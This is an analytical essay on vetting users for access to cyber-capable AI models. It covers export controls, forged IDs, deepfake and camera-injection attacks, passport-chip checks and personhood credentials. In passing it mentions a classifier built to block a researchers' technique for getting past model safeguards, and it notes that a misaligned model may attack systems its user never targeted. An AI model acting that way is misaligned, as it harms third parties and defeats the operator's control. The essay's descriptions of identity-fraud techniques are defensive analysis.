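On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that adequate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions would get access, but that the government did not make clear which ones. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

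The government had to approve release to these partners, but Anthropic did not have to establish each user's nationality, because Lutnick's letter exempted the partners' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, from the licence requirement. In effect, the government stopped asking about each person and accepted the organisation's standing instead. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, could therefore come back before Fable 5, because its users were few enough to list.

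The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, also gives 30 June as the date the controls were lifted. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to detecting and addressing security risks, cooperating with the government on protocols for current and future models, and reporting malicious activity. None of these commitments concerns the identity or nationality of users. Lutnick added that the department could bring the controls back.

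Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Fable 5's return therefore meant more refusals for ordinary programmers, which verified access is supposed to avoid.

The order gave AI companies a reason to collect more information about their users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's analysis, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to assess users' nationality. To be ready for a similar order, a company would have to collect every user's nationality in advance.

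### Whether a verified identity says anything about intent

A passport shows who someone is, but not what they plan to do. A qualified security researcher can work for a criminal group, and an employee of an approved company can misuse its account. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that technical skill does not distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones either, because finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an attack that exploits it.

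OpenAI's answer is that it considers the applicant's intended use and the risks as well as identity, requires legal attestations, and allows testing only on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. It also prohibits some requests even from approved users, and monitors what they do. These conditions help, but an attestation is only a promise, and OpenAI cannot easily confirm that the owner of a system has agreed to a test. An identity document cannot show which systems a user is targeting or whether the work is authorised, and OpenAI wrote in May that it would need more confidence about both to expand responsibly.

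Having given a real name can still deter a user from misuse, whatever they intended when they applied, if the law can reach them. A forger who gives a false name has much less to fear, so cheap forgery weakens the best reply to the objection that identity checks don't reveal intent.

An organisation can offer better evidence, such as years of published fixes, known clients, and staff whom others in the field can vouch for. This record doesn't prove good intentions either, but it is far harder to fake than a photograph of a passport, and the organisation has more to lose. OpenAI therefore has a sound reason to reserve Daybreak Red for organisations.

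Vetting users also doesn't protect against the model's own mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment, where a model may act in ways its user never intended. An honest, verified tester could set a model to work on one system and find that it had attacked another. OpenAI advises customers to run such models in isolated environments and to specify which actions are allowed.

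### Whether vetting favours large organisations

O'Shei mainly objects that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects their products depend on have no comparable budget. The companies get a head start, and independent maintainers have to deal with whatever the new tools find in their code.

OpenAI's rules support part of this complaint. Someone who maintains a widely used program alone can apply for Blue but not for Red, however good their record. The rules support the complaint about price less well, because OpenAI says a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval. Money still matters after approval, since these models need a lot of computing power and, as Axios pointed out in April, not everyone will be willing to pay for it.

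OpenAI has tried to reach smaller defenders in other ways. By April it had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects and set aside $10 million in API credits for security teams. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. Free scanning may be all that many maintainers want, because it can list flaws and propose repairs without requiring them to become security specialists. But subsidies do not change who may apply for Red, so a lone maintainer who wants to test a suspected flaw with GPT-5.6 Cyber still needs an approved organisation or an exception.

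Anthropic's approach raises a similar problem. Anthropic chose the first 40 partners to receive Mythos Preview, and in June the government approved a list of only American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad. A hospital in Canada may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, but only the Ohio hospital could be on the June list.

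Opening the permissive models to every verified individual would address the complaint about large organisations, but OpenAI would then have to rely more on remote document and selfie checks. These checks can handle thousands of applicants, but they reveal little about applicants' intent and are the easiest part of the system to forge. Reviewing organisations one by one provides better evidence but leaves more defenders waiting. Those defenders may lose their head start entirely if attackers obtain equivalent models before anyone has fixed the software the defenders maintain.

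## The case that cheap forgery has broken remote identity checks

An individual who applies for Daybreak Blue, or opens a small account with a compute provider, may have to pass only a remote check of a document and a face. Remote checks have always let some forgeries through, but this mattered less when a good forgery took skill and time, because few people could keep trying. Pessimists argue that generative AI has removed the need for either, so a verified name is now weak evidence of who opened an account.

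### Warnings from officials and industry

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes criminals who obtain a stolen or AI-generated document, make a face swap to match it, and deliver the result by injection attack. A face swap replaces one person's face in a picture or video with another's while keeping the original expressions and movements. One group can repeat these steps to open accounts in bulk. The Forum concludes that identity has become "synthetic, scalable and weaponizable".

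Das and colleagues cite 2024 alerts in which the FBI and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, confirmed that criminals were using generative AI to alter or invent driving licences and other documents for bank, cheque and loan fraud. The alerts are good evidence that criminals use these tools, but not of how often the forgeries pass identity checks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument about voices at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025. He called it crazy that some banks still let customers authorise large transfers with a voiceprint, and said AI had defeated most ways of proving who you are, apart from passwords. NIST's ban on voice comparison for logging in supports his point about voiceprints. He has a commercial interest in the broader claim, because he co-founded a company that offers proof of personhood. Seven months after the conference,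 OpenAI began checking individuals' identities for Trusted Access for Cyber.

### Forged documents and OnlyFake

The best-documented seller of forged documents is OnlyFake, a website run by a Ukrainian named Yuriy Nazarenko. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes how Nazarenko began by editing passport scans by hand, which could take up to a week for a single high-quality fake. He then made reusable templates, and later a website that filled them in with the customer's chosen details. Customers needed no skill and paid about $15. The result could look like a scan or like a photograph of a card lying on a table, which many remote checks ask for.

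Earlier forgers needed more people. Intel 471's *Can deepfakes bypass online ID verifications* describes a service that allegedly employed six experienced forgers to prepare each document by hand. OnlyFake's owner claimed that his site could make up to 20,000 documents a day. Journalists who tried it for 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* received a convincing Californian driving licence almost immediately, and used another of the site's fakes to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. This single success shows that the fakes could pass, but not how often they did. Antipov's *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (2026), a Russian summary of Cox's interview, cites former OKX employees who said the exchange tightened its checks afterwards.

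Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026 to conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the site produced at least about 10,000 fakes between 2021 and 2024, including licences for all fifty states and passports for the United States and about 56 other countries. Customers could buy up to 1,000 at a time. In June a judge ruled that the year he had already spent in jail was enough punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

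At $15 each, 10,000 documents would have earned only $150,000, an eighth of the sum Nazarenko forfeited. The site must have either made many more than 10,000 or had other income, perhaps from selling templates. It also charged bulk buyers less than $15. After reappearing under a new address, it offered 1,000 documents for $1,500, or $1.50 each, according to Biometric Update's *Au10tix researchers discover relaunched fake ID generation site OnlyFake*.

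How much of this was due to AI is uncertain. Das and colleagues call the documents AI-generated, and eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty* says that, according to prosecutors, AI made the automation possible. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention AI. *Chasing OnlyFake* (Indra, 2025), an investigation for a company that sells fraud detection, found signs of generative AI only in the portraits and signatures, and concluded that the term was used mostly for marketing. Nazarenko similarly told Cox that he automated the site first and added generative AI later. According to Antipov, the AI produced faces and backgrounds.

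Templates and ordinary software were therefore probably the main reason the price fell. This hardly weakens the pessimists' case, because a cheap forgery threatens a check however the forger made it. But it means stricter rules for image generators would not have stopped OnlyFake.

AI's part in forgery has grown since then. In early 2025, Indra still thought generative AI could not produce a complete document from scratch because its results were too inconsistent. By mid-2026, Das and colleagues described general-purpose models that could produce increasingly realistic whole documents. They cited a 2025 demonstration in Bengaluru in which a model made highly realistic copies of Indian identity and tax cards. The models still tend to make mistakes when they alter text in non-Latin scripts.

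Das and colleagues also list a case from 2025 in which Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, reportedly used generative AI to forge South Korean military identity cards. The group used the cards in deceptive messages to people in the defence sector. The forgeries had to convince the recipients, so the case is evidence that a hostile group can easily make an official-looking card, but not that such a card would pass an identity check.

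### Faces

Criminals can now buy a forged document together with a fake face to match it, so requiring applicants to show their face does less to limit the use of forged documents. Axios' *Dark web AI defeats human verification on crypto exchanges* (2024) reports that the security company Cato Networks found a tool, sold to money launderers, that produced a passport for a nonexistent person and then a picture or video of that person for the face check.

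The World Economic Forum examined 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera injection tools that people discussed or advertised on criminal forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five of the face-swapping tools could work live, and three of those offered a way to feed the swapped face into an identity check. Six of the 17 preserved fine facial movements well. Three of the injection tools were free, and the rest cost about $10 to $3,000.

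These findings are more modest than the Forum's conclusion about identity. The Forum relied on the makers' documentation and websites for its information about the face-swapping tools, without testing them, and it judged that most of the injection tools could not reliably defeat a modern check. But the newest tools in the sample date from April 2025, and the Forum expected face swaps to become more realistic and easier to obtain during the 12 to 15 months after January 2026, so the sample may well understate what attackers can use at the end of the year.

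A Dutch criminal case is firmer evidence because the forgeries fooled a real bank. In March 2026, prosecutors told the Amsterdam district court that a man had opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The bank asked applicants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie to compare with it, and the man had doctored pictures of his own face to pass the check. He took some of the documents from social media and got others from people who hoped to rent a flat he had advertised. He denied knowing about the deepfakes and said someone else had taken over his computer remotely and made the images.

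The court convicted him in June and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. The final count was 47 accounts, all opened in 2025, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a summary on a Dutch news site. He must also pay the bank more than €13,000 (Drimble, *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, 2026).

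The man used real identity documents, so only the face comparison was likely to expose him. The bank became suspicious when an application combined a woman's document with a man's face. Brightside, which sells fraud training, says in *Deepfake Bank Fraud* that a human reviewer noticed the mismatch. It also says the man had asked ChatGPT how banks verify identity, but made the pictures with separate face-swapping software.

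Hong Kong police arrested eight people in April 2025 over a similar scheme. Brightside and the face-verification vendor iProov (2026) both report that the group used 21 stolen identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts, and that about 30 (68%) succeeded. This rate should not be applied to identity checks in general, because a group that failed every time would have attracted much less police attention.

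### Voices

Most of the documented harm from cloned voices has so far come from deceiving people directly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes a Florida man who impersonated a popular online streamer, partly by using AI to mimic the streamer's voice, and defrauded investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. The European Banking Authority's *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (2026) advises consumers to listen for unnatural intonation, but warns that AI-generated speech can sound very natural.

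The streamer's impostor did not have to pass an identity check. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is a fraudulent account-recovery call. An attacker who must fake both a face and a voice at the same time still has extra work to do. None of the 17 face-swapping tools in the World Economic Forum's sample had built-in voice cloning.

### The cost of repeated attempts

If each attempt to pass a check costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. The expected cost of one success is therefore c/p, which falls in proportion to the price of an attempt. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

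If a check stops 98% of forgeries (p = 2%) and each forged document costs $15, an attacker will need 50 attempts on average to get in, at a total cost of $750. If he makes 100 attempts, for $1,500, he has about an 87% chance of getting in at least once. The table gives the results for other pass rates and for OnlyFake's later bulk price.

| Pass rate (p) | Cost per success at $15 | Cost per success at $1.50 | Chance of success in 10 tries | Chance of success in 100 tries |
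|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $3 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | $150 | $15 | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | $750 | $75 | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | $15,000 | $1,500 | 1% | 10% |

If a forger spent a week making each document by hand and charged $1,000 for it, beating the 2% check would require 50 documents on average, which would cost $50,000 and take about a year. With OnlyFake, beating the same check costs $750. The check still catches the same share of forgeries, but the attacker can afford many more failed attempts.

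The formula also gives an upper limit on the pass rate a provider can allow. An attack is profitable when c/p is less than V, the account's value to the attacker, so the provider must keep p below c/V. For an account worth $10,000, that limit is 0.15% when a forged document costs $15 and 0.015% when it costs $1.50, so a tenfold fall in the price of forgeries cancels out a tenfold improvement in detecting them.

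### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that one rejection does not change the odds of the next attempt, but real attempts are often linked. If 2% of forgers have a method that always passes and the other 98% have one that never does, the average pass rate is still 2%. But a forger who fails once will always fail, so a randomly chosen forger's chance of getting in within a hundred attempts is 2% instead of 87%. Documents made from one template can also share a flaw, and a provider that learns to recognise it can reject them all.

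Links between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who finds a method that works can reuse it, as the man in Amsterdam did dozens of times, and each further account then costs little more than c. Attackers may also learn from rejections, though OpenAI makes this harder by not letting support staff explain why an applicant failed.

The formula also applies only if the attacker can retry without limit. If the provider allows only three attempts, an attacker facing a 2% pass rate has a 6% chance of success. To enforce that limit, however, the provider has to recognise a returning attacker, which is difficult if he uses a new name, document and face each time. Charging for attempts is simpler. If each attempt required a new account with a $20 subscription, the cost per attempt, c, would rise from $15 to $35, and the average cost of a success from $750 to $1,750.

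The $15 price covers only a picture of a document. The attacker may also need a matching face and personal details that appear in official records. Some of these costs arise only once. Software that costs $3,000 adds only $60 per account if the attacker opens 50, which favours organised groups over individuals.

The risk of arrest is harder to measure in dollars. A rejected application may leave the provider with the attacker's internet address, payment details or even real face. Criminals can be careless about such traces. Antipov reports, for example, that Nazarenko withdrew his earnings through an exchange account in his own name. Even a small chance of prison on each attempt can matter more than the price of the document to an attacker within reach of the police, but it will do little to deter someone whose government protects him.

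### From bank accounts to AI accounts

None of the cases above concerns access to AI. OnlyFake's customers mainly wanted to get past checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and the Amsterdam and Hong Kong frauds involved only banks. A letter that Nazarenko received in February 2024 describes a somewhat closer case. According to Antipov, a group of United Nations experts wrote that North Korean IT workers had used OnlyFake's documents to register on freelance job sites, social networks and payment systems. If so, people whom American sanctions are supposed to exclude were already buying false identities to open ordinary online accounts.

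Pessimists can reasonably expect the problem to spread, since AI companies ask individuals for much the same evidence as the banks did. New checks also increase demand for forgeries. The World Economic Forum notes that searches for ways around identity checks rose when Britain's online safety rules took effect in July 2025. The lack of known cases at AI companies is only weak reassurance. A person whose name is on a fraudulent bank account may hear from the bank or the police, but no one may notice if a stranger uses that name to open an account with an AI company.

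However, the calculation is different for an AI account. A thief can turn a bank account into money within hours, but the value of a verified AI account depends on what it unlocks, and Daybreak Blue unlocks very little of the work that OpenAI considers most dangerous. The provider can also monitor how the customer uses the model and close the account, so the attacker may have to pay c/p repeatedly. This protection is weaker if a single session is enough to do the harm.

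The World Economic Forum itself mostly advises verification companies, fraud teams and banks on how to make remote checks harder to fool, and it does not recommend giving the checks up.

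## The case that identity checks can be strengthened

Standards bodies and verification companies accept much of the pessimists' evidence, but conclude only that identity checks can't rely on whether a picture looks real. *Is AI outsmarting you?* (2026), a paper by two employees of the verification company Entrust, concedes that neither people nor older image-analysis software can reliably recognise a deepfake by its appearance. A provider can instead ask for evidence that an image generator cannot produce, such as a government's digital signature or proof that a video came from a real phone's camera.

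A test by Das and colleagues shows how hard it is to detect forged identity cards by appearance alone. They gave nine publicly available detectors and general AI models pictures of 140 synthetic identity cards and 136 genuine samples. When they set each one strictly enough to accept only 1% of the forgeries, it rejected more than 70% of the genuine samples. The general models, which included GPT-5, were no longer the newest, and commercial detectors may do better. But a provider that relied on any of the nine alone would have turned away most honest customers or accepted many more forgeries.

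### Passport chips

An electronic passport has a chip that holds the details printed on the photo page, a digital portrait and a digital signature from the issuing state. Many phones can read the chip when held against the passport. ICAO, the UN agency that sets passport standards, reports in *ePassport basics* that there are more than 140 issuers and over a billion electronic passports in circulation, roughly one for every eight people in the world.

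ICAO's *Security Mechanisms for MRTDs* describes how the signature works. The state computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each group of data on the chip and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The chip reader confirms that the signing certificate traces back to the state's root certificate, checks the signature on the list, then recomputes the hashes from the data and compares them. Changing one letter of a name changes the hash, and a forger cannot sign a new list without the state's key. States usually retire each signing key after three months or 100,000 documents, so a leaked key would cast doubt on a limited number of passports.

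Reading the chip defeats the forgeries that OnlyFake sold, because a picture of a passport has no signature to check. It would also have stopped the man in Amsterdam from using documents he had found on social media. For the attacker, it mainly raises c, the price of an attempt, because each new identity requires a genuine passport or a copy of the data on its chip instead of a $15 picture.

Such copies are a weakness because the signature shows that the data are genuine, but not that they came from the original chip. According to Signicat's *Overview security mechanisms in ePassports*, a vendor's guide, making a copy that passes the signature check is trivial with the right tools. A separate test can detect clones. The original chip holds its own secret key, which never leaves its secure memory. The reader sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with that key, and the reader checks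 the result against a public key that the state has also signed. A clone fails because it lacks the secret key.

However, ICAO's *ePassport validation roadmap tool* explains that states must put a signature on the chip but need not support the clone test. Signicat finds that support varies widely between countries and that older passports may lack it. For those passports, ICAO's advice to inspect the booklet as well is of little use to a company that never handles it. If a verification company stored complete chip readings, a thief who obtained them could also make working copies.

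A provider can be deceived even when the chip is genuine. Das and colleagues warn of relay attacks, in which the attacker passes messages between the reader and a genuine chip somewhere else. The clone test does not detect this, because the genuine chip is answering. The issuing office may also mistakenly accept a morphed photograph that resembles two people and issue a passport that both can use, with a valid signature. Das and colleagues consider failures at the issuing stage rare but potentially systemic. Taking the photograph at the office would prevent applicants from submitting morphed ones.

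A stolen passport still has a genuine chip. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the identity-proofing volume of NIST's SP 800-63-4, therefore does not treat the chip as proof of who is holding the passport. The provider must still compare the applicant's face with the portrait, or use another method such as mailing a code to an address that an official source confirms. The Hong Kong group used stolen identity cards, so the face comparison would have remained the main obstacle even if the banks had read signed data from every card.

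To check a signature, a company also needs the issuing state's certificates. States can share these through a directory run by ICAO. The directory had 110 participants in June 2026, fewer than the number of passport issuers. Lists of root certificates from several states are also available to download. Biometric Update's *ICAO updates e-passport verification platform with advance biometrics sharing options* reports that ICAO launched a new version of the directory for its member states in March 2026 and planned a wider programme, including private companies, for September.

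Cheaper documents can also carry digital signatures. Das and colleagues cite India's Aadhaar identity system, which uses signed QR codes. Software can compare the printed details with the signed ones without contacting a database, so a forger cannot change a name unnoticed. But a printed code has no secret key, so a photograph of it works as well as the original.

### Mobile licences and digital wallets

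A mobile driving licence is a signed digital licence kept in an app on the owner's phone, and a digital identity wallet can hold several such documents. Unlike a passport, both can be protected by a phone that requires a PIN, fingerprint or face scan before it releases any data. Temoshok and colleagues accept that unlocking step, together with the signed data, as proof that the applicant owns the document. The provider doesn't need to judge a new selfie, so a deepfake is no use at that step.

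The security then depends on who can unlock the phone. A relative who knows the PIN can pass, and so can a stranger the owner has agreed to help. Security also depends on how carefully the issuer checked the owner's identity before putting the licence on the phone. If the issuer relied on a photographed card and a selfie, a forger could beat that check and obtain a genuine credential.

Availability is a more immediate problem. Only some US states issue mobile licences. The European Union set 24 December 2026 as the deadline for every member state to offer a wallet, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December, a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission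 was still working on the certification requirements. Wallets will be optional for residents, so even after the launch AI companies will need another way to check Europeans who don't have one.

### Securing the camera

The provider still has to check a face unless it accepts an unlocked phone as proof of ownership. Entrust's paper describes injection as the main way to get sophisticated deepfakes into a check. It reports that injection attacks are growing by roughly 40% a year, but its chart of suspected attacks shows a jump in late 2023 and 2024, then a plateau.

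Device attestation is one defence. The maker builds a secret key into the phone's hardware, and the phone uses it to sign a statement that it is a real device running unaltered software. A program imitating a phone on a computer doesn't have this key. Authenticating the camera sensor goes further, because it ties the images to the part that captured them. Temoshok and colleagues require providers to use some technical control, such as looking for virtual cameras, imitation phones and phones whose owners have removed the built-in restrictions. But they only recommend device attestation and sensor authentication, so a provider can follow the guidelines without using either.

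Attestation also can't detect an unaltered phone filming a deepfake on another screen, because it checks only the phone. Liveness detection has to catch that. Entrust advises companies to capture images in their own app instead of on a web page, where they have less control over the camera, and to stop accepting uploaded files. Customers without a suitable phone would need another way to prove their identity.

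Providers can also look for signs of injection in the video itself. Temoshok and colleagues require them to examine every image and recording for manipulation, and to test their software on known forgeries. Hubert Behaghel, chief technology officer of the verification company Veriff, says in PYMNTS's *Veriff Warns Deepfakes Are Distracting Firms From the Real Identity Problem* that the format of an uploaded video, for example, may not match the phone model that supposedly recorded it. During a live video call, staff can ask the applicant to do something unpredictable, such as passing an object between the camera and their face. Entrust's figures suggest that random prompts can keep successful fraud well below 0.1% of attempts, but they come from a seller's own controlled deployments.

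### Standards for testing injection attacks

Buyers need a way to compare such claims. The established international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers presentation attacks, and Entrust notes that it was not designed for injection attacks. The European standards body CEN approved a specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in October 2024. The specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), defines the attacks and gives guidance on detecting them and planning tests. CEN approved it provisionally for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether to make it a full European standard.

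The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has taken the European text as the starting point for a worldwide standard, ISO/IEC 25456. According to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, ISO set up a joint group of biometrics and information security specialists because injection involves both fields. In July 2026, Persona (2026), which runs identity checks for OpenAI and Anthropic, described the standard as still under development.

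Kévin Carta, who edited both documents, directs a laboratory that sells such tests. A diagram in his 2025 slides, which NIST hosts, shows other points where an attacker could interfere, including the software that compares the faces. A product can therefore do well in injection tests and still be open to attack at those other points.

iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* advertises that the company's product blocked every injection attempt during 40 days of independent testing, while wrongly rejecting 1.3% of genuine users. This is better evidence than a seller's own trial. How much a clean record proves depends on the number of attempts. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true pass rate for that kind of attack is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 attempts. The result also covers only the methods that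 the laboratory tried.

### Retries, meetings and repeated checks

Entrust recommends limiting retries. Device fingerprinting, which recognises a phone or computer from its hardware and software, helps to enforce the limit even if an attacker uses a new name and face each time. The attacker must also change or disguise the device, which makes each attempt harder. Temoshok and colleagues recommend device fingerprinting against automated attacks and duplicate accounts. They also require providers to prevent failed applicants from working out which of their details matched official records, since an attacker could use that information to correct stolen data.

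An in-person check leaves little opportunity for injection, because the provider supplies the camera and a trained employee can handle the document. The check can take place in an office, or at a guarded kiosk with the employee on a screen. A notary can do a similar job for a company without offices, though notarisation by video, which many US states allow, again relies on the applicant's camera. Requiring a visit also slows the opening of accounts in bulk and exposes impostors to arrest. Employees can be bribed, however, and Temoshok and colleagues require safeguards against staff collusion.

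A provider can also repeat the check later, such as when a customer loses a password or asks for a more powerful model, and compare the new selfie with the original. A thief who has taken over the customer's account then has to imitate the customer's face. The comparison is much less useful if an attacker opened the account with a face swap, because he can produce the same false face again.

### The assurance levels in NIST's guidelines

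Temoshok and colleagues combine these measures into three identity assurance levels. They also sort documents and other evidence into three strengths. "Fair" evidence, such as a bank or phone account, comes from an organisation that followed formal procedures to identify its customer. "Strong" evidence also has a portrait or other biometric, and its issuer is subject to regular public oversight. "Superior" evidence must also have the issuer's digital signature, and the issuer must have dealt with the person in an attended session.

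| Level | Evidence | Link to the applicant | Setting | Intended to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of any strength | A code sent to a confirmed address, control of an account, or a face comparison | Remote or in person | Mass automated applications, invented people, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Stricter versions of the same methods, covering every piece of evidence in a remote check | Remote or in person | Basic forgery, stolen documents, deception of applicants or staff |
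| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | A face or other biometric comparison, with a sample kept on file | In person or at a supervised kiosk | Advanced forgery and theft |

A passport counts as superior evidence only if the provider verifies its signature. If the provider only photographs it, the passport counts as strong evidence. A customer can therefore still qualify for the middle level with two photographed documents, without the provider reading a chip.

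The guidelines also limit the share of attacks that may succeed in testing. Software that examines photographed documents may accept up to 10% of forgeries, and remote biometric checks must accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks by impostors. These are minimum standards, and a good product may do far better. For injected media, Temoshok and colleagues require providers to record how often their detectors miss the forgeries used in testing, but set no maximum miss rate.

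### When layers help

Because each measure has weaknesses, specialists combine several. Behaghel argues that a deepfake attacks only the layer that analyses images, while a well-designed system also examines the device and the network connection. Das and colleagues want image analysis, signed data and consistency checks to work together, so that the whole check does not fail when one part does. Combining layers helps less if the same attacks can get past several of them.

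The chance that an attack passes checks A and B is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the chance that an attack that passes A also passes B. Suppose each check on its own lets through 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, passing A doesn't change the chance of passing B, so 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks get through both. If every attack that passes A also passes B, then P(B | A) is 100% and 5% get through both, so the second check adds no protection.

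Most pairs of checks fall in between. If p is the pass rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the pass rate for both together is p² + ρp(1 − p). The table uses p = 5% and the $15 forgery from the earlier calculations.

| Correlation (ρ) | Attacks that pass both checks | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | $6,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | about $2,070 |
| 0.3 | 1.68% | about $900 |
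| 0.5 | 2.63% | about $570 |
| 1 | 5% | $300 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between checks nearly triples the number of attacks that get through. Adding more checks does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose 4% of attackers have a tool that defeats every image-based check, and the rest pass each check about 1% of the time. Each check alone lets through about 5% of attackers, but two or even ten together still let through about 4%. Three independent checks with the same 5% rate would let through about 0.01%.

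Combining face matching with liveness detection may add little protection, because both may receive the same injected video. Device and network signals are more useful if the attacker has to fake them separately, but Entrust reports that injection software can convincingly imitate a legitimate phone and its camera. A signed passport and a face comparison are more independent of each other, since stealing a document and producing a convincing deepfake are different tasks. A code sent by post is more independent still. Temoshok and colleagues think the delay deters large-scale attacks, though a relative may intercept the letter.

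If the document and face checks each only just met NIST's limits and failed independently, about 0.7% of attacks would pass both. At $15 an attempt, each success would cost an attacker about $2,140 on average. If the two checks' failures overlapped completely, 7% of attacks would pass, and each success would cost about $214.

Adding layers can also cause more honest customers to be rejected. If applicants must pass two independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of genuine people, 9.75% of genuine applicants will fail at least one. No number of layers will stop a straw account holder, whose document, face, phone and address are all genuine.

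### What AI companies and compute providers use today

The published requirements of OpenAI and Anthropic still mainly ask individuals for a photograph of a physical document, sometimes with a selfie. Anthropic does not accept mobile licences. One photographed document and a matching selfie would meet NIST's evidence rule for the lowest level, but for the middle level the company would also have to verify something else, such as a phone account. Persona may also check the device or video without the applicant noticing. OpenAI's security keys protect accounts and its business reviews help it vet organisations, but neither makes a photographed licence harder to forge.

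A compute provider that meets a frontier-scale customer's directors could read their passport chips at the meeting. For small customers, it would have to read the chips remotely because it cannot afford to visit them. The November 2026 export rule does not prescribe a method for checking an individual.

Reading passport chips would be a practical improvement for both kinds of company, but it would achieve little if it were optional. If applicants could choose between a chip and a photographed licence, forgers would choose the licence. Temoshok and colleagues address this by requiring all the routes a provider offers to give comparable assurance overall. An AI company could accept a photographed licence for ordinary accounts but require a chip or a meeting for less restricted models. People without an electronic passport or a suitable phone could choose the meeting. That would give OpenAI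 firmer grounds for readmitting individuals to Daybreak Red, although the company would still have to judge what they intended to do there.

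## The case for proving personhood instead of identity

An AI company can learn a user's name more reliably by reading a passport chip, but it doesn't need the name to enforce a ban or limit each user to one free trial. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a digital credential that shows a service only that its holder is a real person who has not already signed up.

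Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, worry that one person can use AI to pretend to be many people. Running many false accounts used to take a lot of human labour, but AI systems can increasingly write, speak and browse as people do, and they cost less each year. Asking everyone for a photographed document and a selfie would give a service more information than it needs, and AI can forge both. Adler and colleagues fear that without an alternative, institutions may tie people's legal names to a complete record of what they do online.

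The proposal by Adler and colleagues assumes that AI cannot pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography. If a person must take some real-world step to get the credential, and cryptography protects it afterwards, a deepfake does not help anyone make one. The risk of forgery moves to enrolment. The proposal would let an issuer accept a passport as evidence that its holder once appeared before an official, but an issuer that looked only at a photograph of the passport would end up giving credentials to people who bought fake passport images from OnlyFake.

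### Two requirements

The first requirement is a credential limit. An issuer gives each person at most one credential and uses expiry dates or repeated checks to reduce theft and transfer. The second requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. Each service knows the user by a different pseudonym, and neither the issuer nor the services can link the pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers. If there were only one, people who distrusted its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential. Having several lets one person hold a few credentials, so a service that accepts three issuers must expect some people to open three accounts. That is still far fewer than the thousands that one person can open today.

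### How the credential works

At enrolment, an app on the user's phone generates two linked numbers: a secret key, which stays on the phone, and a public key. The issuer confirms that the user has not enrolled before and lets them add one public key to a list.

To open an account, the phone sends the service a cryptographic proof that it holds a secret key matching one of the public keys on the list. This is a zero-knowledge proof, meaning it reveals nothing else, so the service can't tell which public key matches.

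That alone would not prevent a second account, because each new proof could have come from anyone on the list. So the phone also sends a tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier:

tag = H(secret key, service name)

H is a one-way function, easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The zero-knowledge proof also covers the tag, so the user cannot invent one. A key always produces the same tag at a given service and an unrelated tag at any other. Adler and colleagues trace the idea to electronic cash, where a similar number exposes anyone who spends a coin twice.

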